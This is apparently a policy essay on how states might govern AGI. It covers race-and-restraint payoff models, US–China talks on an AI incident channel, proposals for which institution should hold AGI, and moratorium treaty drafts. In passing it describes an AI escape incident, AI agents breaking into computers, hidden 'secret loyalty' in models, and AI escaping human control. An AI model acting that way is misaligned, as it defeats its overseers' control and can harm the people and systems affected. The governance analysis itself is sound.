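- A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below 50%, of beating one that accelerates. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance.
- If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c.

A country that accelerates alone raises its expected reward by (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is 16 when A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The table shows one country's expected reward at two levels of harm.

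| Harm | Its own pace | Other country at baseline | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| c = 10 | Accelerated | 66 | 50 |
| c = 30 | Baseline | 60 | 14 |
| c = 30 | Accelerated | 46 | 30 |

When the harm is 10, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what the other does. Both end up with 50, although they could have had 60 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back would be worthless because each country would gain by breaking it.

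When the harm is 30, a country does best by copying the other. If both hold back, neither gains by switching. The same is true if both accelerate, because the harm will happen anyway. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 53% chance (16 ÷ 30) that the other will too. If the harm were 160, the threshold would be 10%. Verification can raise a country's confidence above the threshold, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it wouldn't change what either country does.

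Sharing the benefits can make mutual restraint stable by reducing what a country gains from accelerating alone. If the loser received 60 instead of 20, accelerating alone would raise a country's expected reward by only 8, so even a harm of 10 would outweigh the gain.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose once and keep their pace round after round until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In each such round a country earns C if both hold back, or F if it accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is then stable if

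((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

With c = 10 and the other numbers as before, the middle bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country has to earn at least 0.67 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 6 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, unless both sides think the harm outweighs the advantage of winning.

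The countries can also hold back under the threat that if either accelerates, both will race permanently. When AGI is still unlikely in any one round, this works as long as both countries do better by going slowly together than by racing. The threat depends on verification too, because each country must be able to tell when the other has accelerated.

This model helps show what an agreement has to change, but it is too simple to predict what governments will do. It leaves out attacks and assumes the loser always gains something from AGI. If losing meant ruin, say B = −100, the improvement from accelerating alone would be 40, and a harm of 30 would no longer make restraint stable. The model also assumes that both governments judge the risks the same way, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be false.

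### Mazarr's exchange of pledges

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would make this promise official doctrine, offer some transparency, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. The two countries could also cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to create biological weapons.

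The rest of the plan would protect the United States if the promises failed. American intelligence services would follow China's progress closely, the government would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and the country would prepare for attacks and accidents by hardening its infrastructure and dispersing its AI sites.

Mazarr admits that promises alone won't be enough, because there is too little trust. His pledge is easier to enforce than a promise not to misuse AGI. A state that broke the pledge by bombing a data centre would face retaliation from a country that was still strong, whereas if a state misused AGI after gaining a decisive advantage, there might be nobody able to retaliate. Covert sabotage would be harder to punish. His plan therefore relies mostly on resilience, since a country that can survive a broken promise has less need to believe it.

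The plan depends on superintelligence emerging over many steps and at different times in different fields. Mazarr says most reports on official Chinese views suggest that experts there also expect a gradual competition. He accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change this. His measures also partly conflict, because dispersing and concealing AI sites makes transparency harder, and heavy American investment may look to Beijing like a bid for dominance.

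### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about these dangers. On 25 September 2026, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wants to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi calls for keeping it under human control.

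The announcement left out most of the details the channel would need to work. It gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

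VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported experts' views on what might trigger an alert between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an alert might follow when an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

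This channel could help with misunderstandings that might follow an escape like OpenAI's in July. But a government can't report an escape that the company hasn't noticed, and in July the victim noticed first. An aggressor would also claim that its attack was an accident, so alerts would be more convincing if they arrived before the victim found the intrusion and included logs that the victim could check.

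US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control,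 according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

An unwritten promise that nobody can check is among the weakest forms of assurance, and this one addresses only the fear that machines might start a war. A person could still order an attack that an AGI had planned. In the same week, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead. If Mueller is right that actions count for more than words, Chinese officials probably learned more from the chip rules than from the promise.

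The talks still have some value. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the talks might persuade both sides that c is large, which both must believe before mutual restraint can be stable.

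### Reassuring the public and reassuring a rival

In September 2026 Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and ANI reported that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see problems before a model's release, and would be especially useful if they could examine internal models and publish their findings without the company's approval.

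Such evaluators would mainly reassure people at home. American voters can press Congress to act on a bad report, journalists can question the evaluators, and a court may be able to protect evaluators who speak out. Beijing can do none of this, and it would probably suspect that Washington could order the evaluators to withhold anything related to national security.

A favorable safety evaluation might even alarm a rival, because a system that reliably does what its owners want makes a better weapon. Suppose Chinese officials think an American project has a 20% chance of ruining their country by accident and a 30% chance of ruining it on purpose. If evaluators then find the system obedient, the officials might lower their first estimate to 5% but raise their second to 40%. The total would fall only from 50% to 45%.

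| Measure | Public at home | Rival government |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Independent warnings about accidents and abuse | Some evidence about accidents, little about intentions |
| Auditors and board committees under the White House accord | Some pressure on companies | Very little, since the rival may fear the White House more than the companies |
| Incident channel | Little, if the messages stay secret | Quicker explanations after an accident |
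| Foreign inspectors who count chips | Little, and they may arouse fears of spying | Good evidence of a project's size |
| Limits on data centres | Some protection against a reckless race | Time to respond if the limits fail |

To convince a foreign state, an institution would have to admit inspectors chosen by that state and let them report home freely. Rivals have accepted this before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors lived beside an American missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors beside a Soviet one at Votkinsk, for 13 years. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but did not enter the production halls. Foreign inspectors at a data centre's gate could count the chips going in without touching the company's networks. The US–China announcements of September and November 2026 contain nothing of this kind.

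## Comparing the institutions proposed to hold AGI

Four kinds of institution could hold AGI: a private company, a national government, a group of allied democracies, or a global authority. Only companies are publicly known to run leading AGI projects today, so the evidence about the other three comes from proposals and older technologies. The table gives short answers to five questions about each.

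| | Private company | National project | Allied democracies | Global authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands it? | Founders, executives and a board | The head of government | A board on which the United States has most of the votes | A board of governments, including rivals |
| Who could seize it? | Its own government | The officials who run it | The United States, as host of half the computers | The countries that host its sites |
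| Who is left out? | People without shares, and most of those with them | Everyone abroad | Rivals, and most poorer countries | Few governments, but many of their citizens |
| How secure could it be? | About SL3 today | Possibly SL5 | Possibly SL5, with staff from many countries to vet | Probably the least secure |
| What would a rival fear? | That the company's government will take over | Domination by an enemy state | Permanent exclusion by an enemy alliance | A secret project in another member state |

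### Companies and their governments

A company can keep control of an AGI only if its government allows it to. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note from the organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if an intelligence explosion made the first AGI project powerful enough to rule the world. It judges a private company the least likely developer to end up in that position, because the company's government starts with far more force, can watch what the company is doing, and can step in once the company is clearly becoming very powerful.

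A government could take over an AI company gradually. Officials might begin with informal visits to follow the company's progress, then place staff inside it, and later insist on approving its research. The United States already has many of the legal powers it would need. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists several that it uses on defence contractors, including security clearances, limits on foreign investors, and a law that can force companies to disclose their capabilities and fill government orders first. AI companies' own warnings have also made it hard for them to claim in court that their products have no bearing on national security. Anthropic, for example, has warned that its technology could one day kill up to 8 billion people, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

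A 2026 dispute showed how much pressure a government can apply without seizing anything. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but did not allow it to use the company's AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use", Anthropic refused, and in March the Secretary of War declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

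In August a federal court in California set aside one designation because the law behind it required sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) notes that the government may now be able to use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it.

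Anthropic kept its models and its restrictions, and other parts of the government could still buy from it. So a company can refuse its government something, which a national project could hardly do. But the refusal protects foreigners only if other suppliers refuse too. A Chinese planner who read the rulings would probably conclude that the Pentagon will get the AI it wants from some supplier.

The government could also become a part-owner. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity. President Trump said "I might" when asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He pointed to the government's 2025 purchase of about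 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, which did not include a board seat. A stake like that would share profits with the public but give officials little control. A "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions, would be a mild form of nationalisation.

Forethought also objects to private AGI because company law was never designed or tested to govern political power. A chief executive with an obedient AGI might outwit the board or ignore it. And if the government is going to intervene anyway, officials will end up setting up a national project in a hurry, without other countries. Anyone judging a company's readiness should therefore ask whether its government has a plan for taking over, and whether that plan includes checks on the people who would then be in charge.

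### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes keeping AGI in companies but letting investors worldwide buy shares in them. He calls this Open Global Investment and regards the present situation as a rough version of it. In his most detailed example, one publicly traded American company develops AGI, but he is neutral on whether there should be one such company or several.

The company would have three classes of shares. All would pay profits, but a Class A share would carry 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world might buy Class A. The company could reserve Classes B and C for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and allocate Class C to founders and other key parties. Foreign governments, including rivals, could buy shares up to perhaps 20% per country. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration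 and wants both profits and votes to be widely distributed.

With these numbers, however, a few shareholders could easily end up with most of the votes. Suppose 90% of the shares are Class A, 9% are Class B and 1% are Class C. The Class C holders would have 85% of the votes. If China bought a fifth of the company, all in Class A, it would have only 1.7% of the votes, even if it were the largest investor.

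Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 put part of the idea into practice. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from this sale and a concurrent private one, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The buyers included two of its suppliers, Google, which paid about $10 billion, and the chip company Broadcom, which paid about $1 billion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters, all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9%, and a separate trust elects most of the board. An investor who bought a fifth of the ordinary shares would therefore have about 10% of the general vote and no say over most directors.

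Anthropic's arrangement protects its mission from impatient shareholders and would also stop a hostile state from buying control. But it gives foreigners a share of the profits without real control, and a rival worried about its survival cares mainly about control.

Bostrom defends his model by comparing it with a nationalised American project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He measures the inequality of each arrangement with a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient is about 0.96 for a project that belongs equally to all Americans and nobody else, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. The difference is small, and the second figure measures wealth rather than votes. The coefficient for votes would be higher in a company with founders' shares. Taxes on the profits would spread the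 money further, although most of the tax would go to the host country.

One commenter on a republished version of the paper, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objects that the plan would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors whose work had made the world more dangerous. A reply suggests extra taxes on the largest gains, which would reduce the windfall but not the founders' voting power.

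### Whether the shares would survive a crisis

Bostrom argues that shares would be safer than a treaty. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy afterward. But in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped develop, and Britain had to build its own bomb at great expense. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. Property has stronger protection because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes it, and foreign shareholders can sue.

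He also acknowledges the exceptions. Emergency laws allow the president to freeze or seize foreign assets during a national security crisis, though courts can often review this and owners sometimes receive compensation later. An award can take more than a century, as it did after the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1877. The Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million in 1980.

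In 2022 the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. A freeze doesn't change who legally owns an asset, but it prevents the owner from selling and could stop it from voting or collecting dividends. Chinese shareholders in an American AGI company would probably keep control of their shares through a recession or a trade dispute, but probably not through a war over Taiwan, or even the weeks before one.

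If China owned 20% of a company worth $5 trillion, attacking the company would put $1 trillion at risk, about 5% of China's yearly economic output. But if Washington froze the shares as soon as a crisis began, when deterrence matters most, they would no longer give China a reason to hold back. The shares would deter an attack only if the United States left them alone while relations were at their worst.

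Bostrom suggests physical safeguards for this reason. The company could put data centres and copies of its weights abroad, where other governments could seize them if Washington broke its word. Another option is to give a group of countries cryptographic keys, so that the American data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending approval. If nine countries held keys and at least four had to approve, any six could stop the machines by withholding approval, but five could not. Such a safeguard would reassure foreigners much more than shares would, but Washington would be much less likely to accept it because it would give foreign governments a veto over an American industry.

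Even with secure shares, a rival country would still worry about its own defence. Bostrom thinks the host government might refuse to sell its best AI abroad, so countries such as China might continue their own projects while investing in the American one. He claims only that they might race a little less urgently. He thinks a share in the winner might help persuade a rival to step back if governments became convinced that a race was extremely likely to end in disaster.

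### A single national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made its first recommendation that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment its highest priority for supplies. Despite the program's name, the companies could have remained private and continued to compete with each other.

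A foreign government might not notice the difference. The proposal called for a race, came from a commission with the opponent's name in its title, and was named after a project whose bombs destroyed two cities. It therefore risked much of the provocation that Katzke and Futerman describe in *The Manhattan Trap*, but would not have provided a single commander or set of safeguards.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider three effects of full centralisation and find only one of them fairly clear.

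A single AGI project would have no Western competitors to race against, so it could spend more time on safety. Pooling the West's computers might also lengthen its lead over China and leave time for a pause before superintelligence. But China might centralise its own AI development in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who created the project to beat China might also find it very hard to stop. Competition between companies has some advantages too, since rivals examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their competitors.

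The effect of centralisation on security depends on how thieves respond. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the state, but it would be a more valuable target. Suppose four companies each had a 10% chance of losing their best model to China in a given year. The chance that at least one lost it would be 34%. A single project with a 15% chance would be a large improvement. But if China tried so much harder that the chance rose to 40%, centralisation would have made theft more likely.

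Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the expertise to discover a secret loyalty in its models. It would have less reason to sell good AI to everyone else, which would leave the public weaker relative to the project. It would also work more closely with one president. The internal checks that other writers propose for such a project would help, but a leader could reverse those policies more easily than eliminate competitors.

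Their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but they call this very uncertain and say readers shouldn't be confident that centralising would be good. Their view depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. A reader who thought it was 50% would care more about ending the race between companies, and might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship to do so.

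They also reject the argument that centralisation is inevitable and should therefore be done early and well. As long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market has room for at least two projects, and a government can get what it needs through contracts. They would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges. For instance, a national project might only train and test the basic models, then share models nearly as good as its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them.

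A national project has a diplomatic advantage that their comparison leaves out. A president who commands the only American project can promise to stop it and then do so. If several companies are building AGI, the president first has to get every company to comply, and foreign inspectors have more sites to visit. A rival might therefore find it easier to make a deal about a national project, even if it finds such a project more frightening than a company.

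### A project of allied democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design meant to keep the advantages of a single project while preventing any one country from controlling superintelligence. The design is based on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite communications network from 1964. Intelsat's members invested in the system, shared the returns and voted roughly in proportion to their stakes.

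The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four others whose companies are essential for making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invite other countries to join and hire one or more existing companies to build the AGI. Members would agree not to train any AI with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 at 40% of its peak speed, it would pass that limit in about 13 days.

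The equity would be divided as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | In proportion to equity |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the AGI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block a major decision.

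If companies bought all of the last 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes. That is slightly more than two-thirds, so the requirement for founders' agreement would be the only remaining limit on American power.

Physical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half the computers would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and the project would encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them required at least two-thirds of the founders. Forethought wants these measures mainly to prevent the United States from taking over once AGI exists.

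Encryption and kill switches might not be enough. A model has to be decrypted on the chips that run it, and half of those chips would be on American soil, among American engineers and soldiers. Kill switches also create a new weakness. If each of nine governments could stop the project alone, and each had a 5% chance in a given year of misusing its switch or losing it to hackers, the chance of at least one such stoppage that year would be 37%. Bostrom's rule, which requires several countries to act together, would be safer.

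Forethought gives several reasons why Washington might still agree. Allies would share the cost, which for the largest training run might reach $1 trillion by 2030. They could guarantee supplies of chips, and their researchers might be more willing to take part. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make the chips. Forethought admits that many such threats are far from likely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe in an intelligence explosion. But if American leaders expect superintelligence within a year, they have less reason to fear losing next year's chip supply.

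The history of Intelsat gives some reason to hope that the United States would accept limits on its power. It began with a 61% share, but a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the vote. Forethought similarly proposes temporary rules, which members would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But with Intelsat, other countries could develop their own satellites, and their bargaining position improved over time. Under an AGI monopoly, their position might steadily weaken, and the United States would have little reason to give up votes in a second negotiation.

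### How the alliance would look from Beijing

Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it presumes the United States would refuse to include it. China could join later, and the design also leaves out Taiwan, partly to make this easier. Even outside the project, China would receive benefits if it stopped training the most advanced models. These include cheap access to some of the project's AI, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that kept training such models would lose all AI-related trade.

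China would be guaranteed only about 0.9% of the profits, from the 5% of equity split by population and the 5% split equally among countries. If the project made $1 trillion a year, China would receive about $9 billion, or a little over $6 per person. It could buy more equity as a member, but a majority of two-thirds of the founders and two-thirds of the votes could refuse it membership. The same majority would decide whether China was in good standing, so China's main rival and that rival's allies could end the payments.

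Forethought recommends generous benefits for outsiders because the prospect of a world government might otherwise drive them to theft, reckless haste or missile strikes. That reasoning is sound, but money is easier to deliver than a credible promise to respect their sovereignty. In return, China would give up its own frontier AI, the one thing that might protect it if the alliance broke that promise. A share of the profits would not solve this commitment problem.

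China's leaders have already objected to this kind of arrangement. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology might become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. An alliance of America's closest intelligence partners and the countries that supply its chips would closely fit that description.

The design might reassure a Chinese planner somewhat, because nine governments are less likely than one to agree on a war of conquest, and four could stop the release of a weapon. Allied officials might also leak plans that an American project would keep secret. An attack on the project would be an attack on several countries, some with nuclear weapons or under American protection, so China would have to expect a stronger response. The design might therefore deter an attack better than a national project would, without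 making China feel much safer.

### A global authority and the Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a global authority for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, had developed the idea that spring. The committee and its advisers thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting material from plants they owned, so they wanted an international body to own the uranium mines and dangerous plants itself. The body would spread the plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would be alerted while they still had plants on theirs.

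Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but a Soviet veto could block it in the Security Council. Talks continued without success until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

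Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any version of the plan. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and his spies were supplying American designs. The plan would have opened his country to inspectors and put its uranium under a body in which he expected America's friends to outvote him. Meanwhile the Americans would have kept their bombs, and they could have kept their knowledge of how to build them forever. In July 1946, while the delegates were still negotiating, the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific.

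Most of these obstacles would recur with AGI. China would expect to be outvoted in most bodies the United States would agree to join, and neither country would willingly give up its veto over punishment. Both already have large AI industries and would have to halt them before knowing whether the authority worked. The leading country could hand over its model weights and secretly keep a copy, and its researchers would remember their methods.

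Seizure would also be harder to reverse, because other countries would have less time to respond. A country that took over a uranium plant in 1946 would have needed many months to make bombs, whereas the host of an AGI data centre could use the model the same day it seized the site, unless the authority had locked the model in a way the host could not undo.

Some conditions are better now. Neither the United States nor China has a monopoly, so they could give up comparable things at the same time, which might make it easier to settle who disarms first. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, which gives an authority something to control. Both governments also have reason to fear that an AI could escape human control and act on its own, a risk the bomb did not pose.

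Bostrom raises two practical objections to a global project. First, it would have to protect its secrets while employing people from nearly 200 countries, some perhaps with diplomatic immunity. Second, it would not stop others from building AGI unless governments banned competing projects, and governments that agreed to a ban might also accept the company he proposes. The second objection seems too strong. As Bostrom concedes, China might close its laboratories for an authority it helped to run but not for an American company in which it held shares. The first is harder to answer, although an authority that owned only the chips and data centres, and licensed their use, would have fewer secrets to lose than one that built AGI itself.

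### Choosing between them

The choice depends on which failure a reader thinks most likely. Competing companies offer the best protection against a dictator but are the least able to slow down together. A national project could slow down on one person's order, but that same authority could turn it into a tyranny. The alliance would reduce that danger but would be somewhat slower, and it would exclude the main rival. Only a global authority offers that rival a real share of command, but it is the institution governments are least likely to create in time.

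These forms can also follow one another. If AGI arrives soon, a company will almost certainly hold it first, and the main question will be what that company's government does next. Preparing both limits on a government takeover and an offer to allies and rivals would therefore be useful even to people who want AGI to stay in private hands.

| Form | What it gains | What it gives up | When it would be the better choice |
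|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies, with worldwide share ownership | Several centres of power, quick decisions, and profits for investors abroad | Strong security, an easy way to stop together, and real control for foreign shareholders | AGI develops gradually, no company gets far ahead, and governments respect property even in a crisis |
| National project | State security, one commander who can order a halt, and one party for rivals to negotiate with | Independent checks, and any stake for people abroad | The race between companies is the main danger, and courts and legislators can still restrain the leader |
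| Allied democracies | Shared costs, control of the chip supply, and some limits on the United States | Speed, simplicity, and the trust of excluded rivals | Allies can bargain before AGI exists, and the project can protect outsiders with more than promises |
| Global authority | A share of command for every major power, and the best chance of ending the race | Speed, secrecy, and probably some competence | The United States and China both fear losing control more than losing the race, and inspectors can find secret projects |

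## Waiting until an institution is ready

If no institution is fit to hold AGI, one answer is not to build it until one is. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for doing so. A ban would still require an institution to count chips and inspect data centres, but that job is easier than commanding an AGI, which the institution would never have to do.

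### MIRI's four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the risks of each.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
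| US National Project | The United States races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold each other back with threats, as in MAIM | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The Off Switch is the set of laws, institutions and technical tools that would let countries stop AI development together whenever they chose. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium, perhaps for decades, until researchers have good grounds to think they can continue without a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher want the Off Switch first, and argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the world to be able to carry one out.

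Anthropic came close to this view in June 2026. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), the company wanted the world to be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that its condition for a pause was that several well-funded developers in several countries stop on the same terms.

The ratings are the judgement of two people who favour a halt. The "low" rating for war is the hardest to accept, because somebody has to stop the countries that refuse to join the halt.

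### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it and press every other country to join. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

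The draft limits training by the number of operations a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

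These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Colossus 2 at 40% of its peak speed would pass 10²⁴ in 19 minutes. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips and continue running old models. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small unregistered cluster would be of little use for cheating.

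The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods would undermine any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²², and nobody would have to report it. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could enforce the ban through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

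Some research would probably continue even under a well-enforced ban. If it made training just 1.2 times as efficient each year, training the same model would take about a hundredth of the computing power after 25 years. A halt lasting decades would therefore need increasingly tight limits on computing power.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that ran the inspections. The council could make new decisions only if both members agreed, and either could veto the technical body. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

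The draft may already be out of date. It was expected to be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025. The aim was to halt before anyone trained a model that could do much of AI research itself, because governments would then have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reported METR's estimate that AI research at Anthropic was moving twice as fast by October 2026, probably in large part because of automation. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from a 30% speed-up to a tripling, and Anthropic had restricted what METR could examine and publish. If the central estimate is roughly right, a halt that began now would need the more intrusive controls the draft was meant to avoid.

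### Aguirre's caps

In *Keep the Future Human*, published eight months earlier, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes limits on running models as well as training them. He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, while letting companies keep building "Tool AI" that lacks the full combination. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and the running of a system at 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about what 100,000 H100s can do. At that speed, a training run at his limit would take 116 days.

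| | MIRI's draft | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Limit on running a model | None on approved uses of old models | 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Research | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence | No ban among his main measures |
| Main means of control | Inspectors at declared sites | Laws, and security features built into chips |
| First step | Talks between governments | Any country can begin with reporting rules and liability |

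Aguirre's training limit is 1,000 times as high as MIRI's, so his plan is easier for companies to accept but leaves less margin for error. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

His second cap is meant to stop AI from working too fast for people to follow. A system at the cap could do the work of 1,000 to 10 million people, based on the range of estimates for the human brain that Davidson and colleagues use. The cap would slow an automated research effort but might not prevent one.

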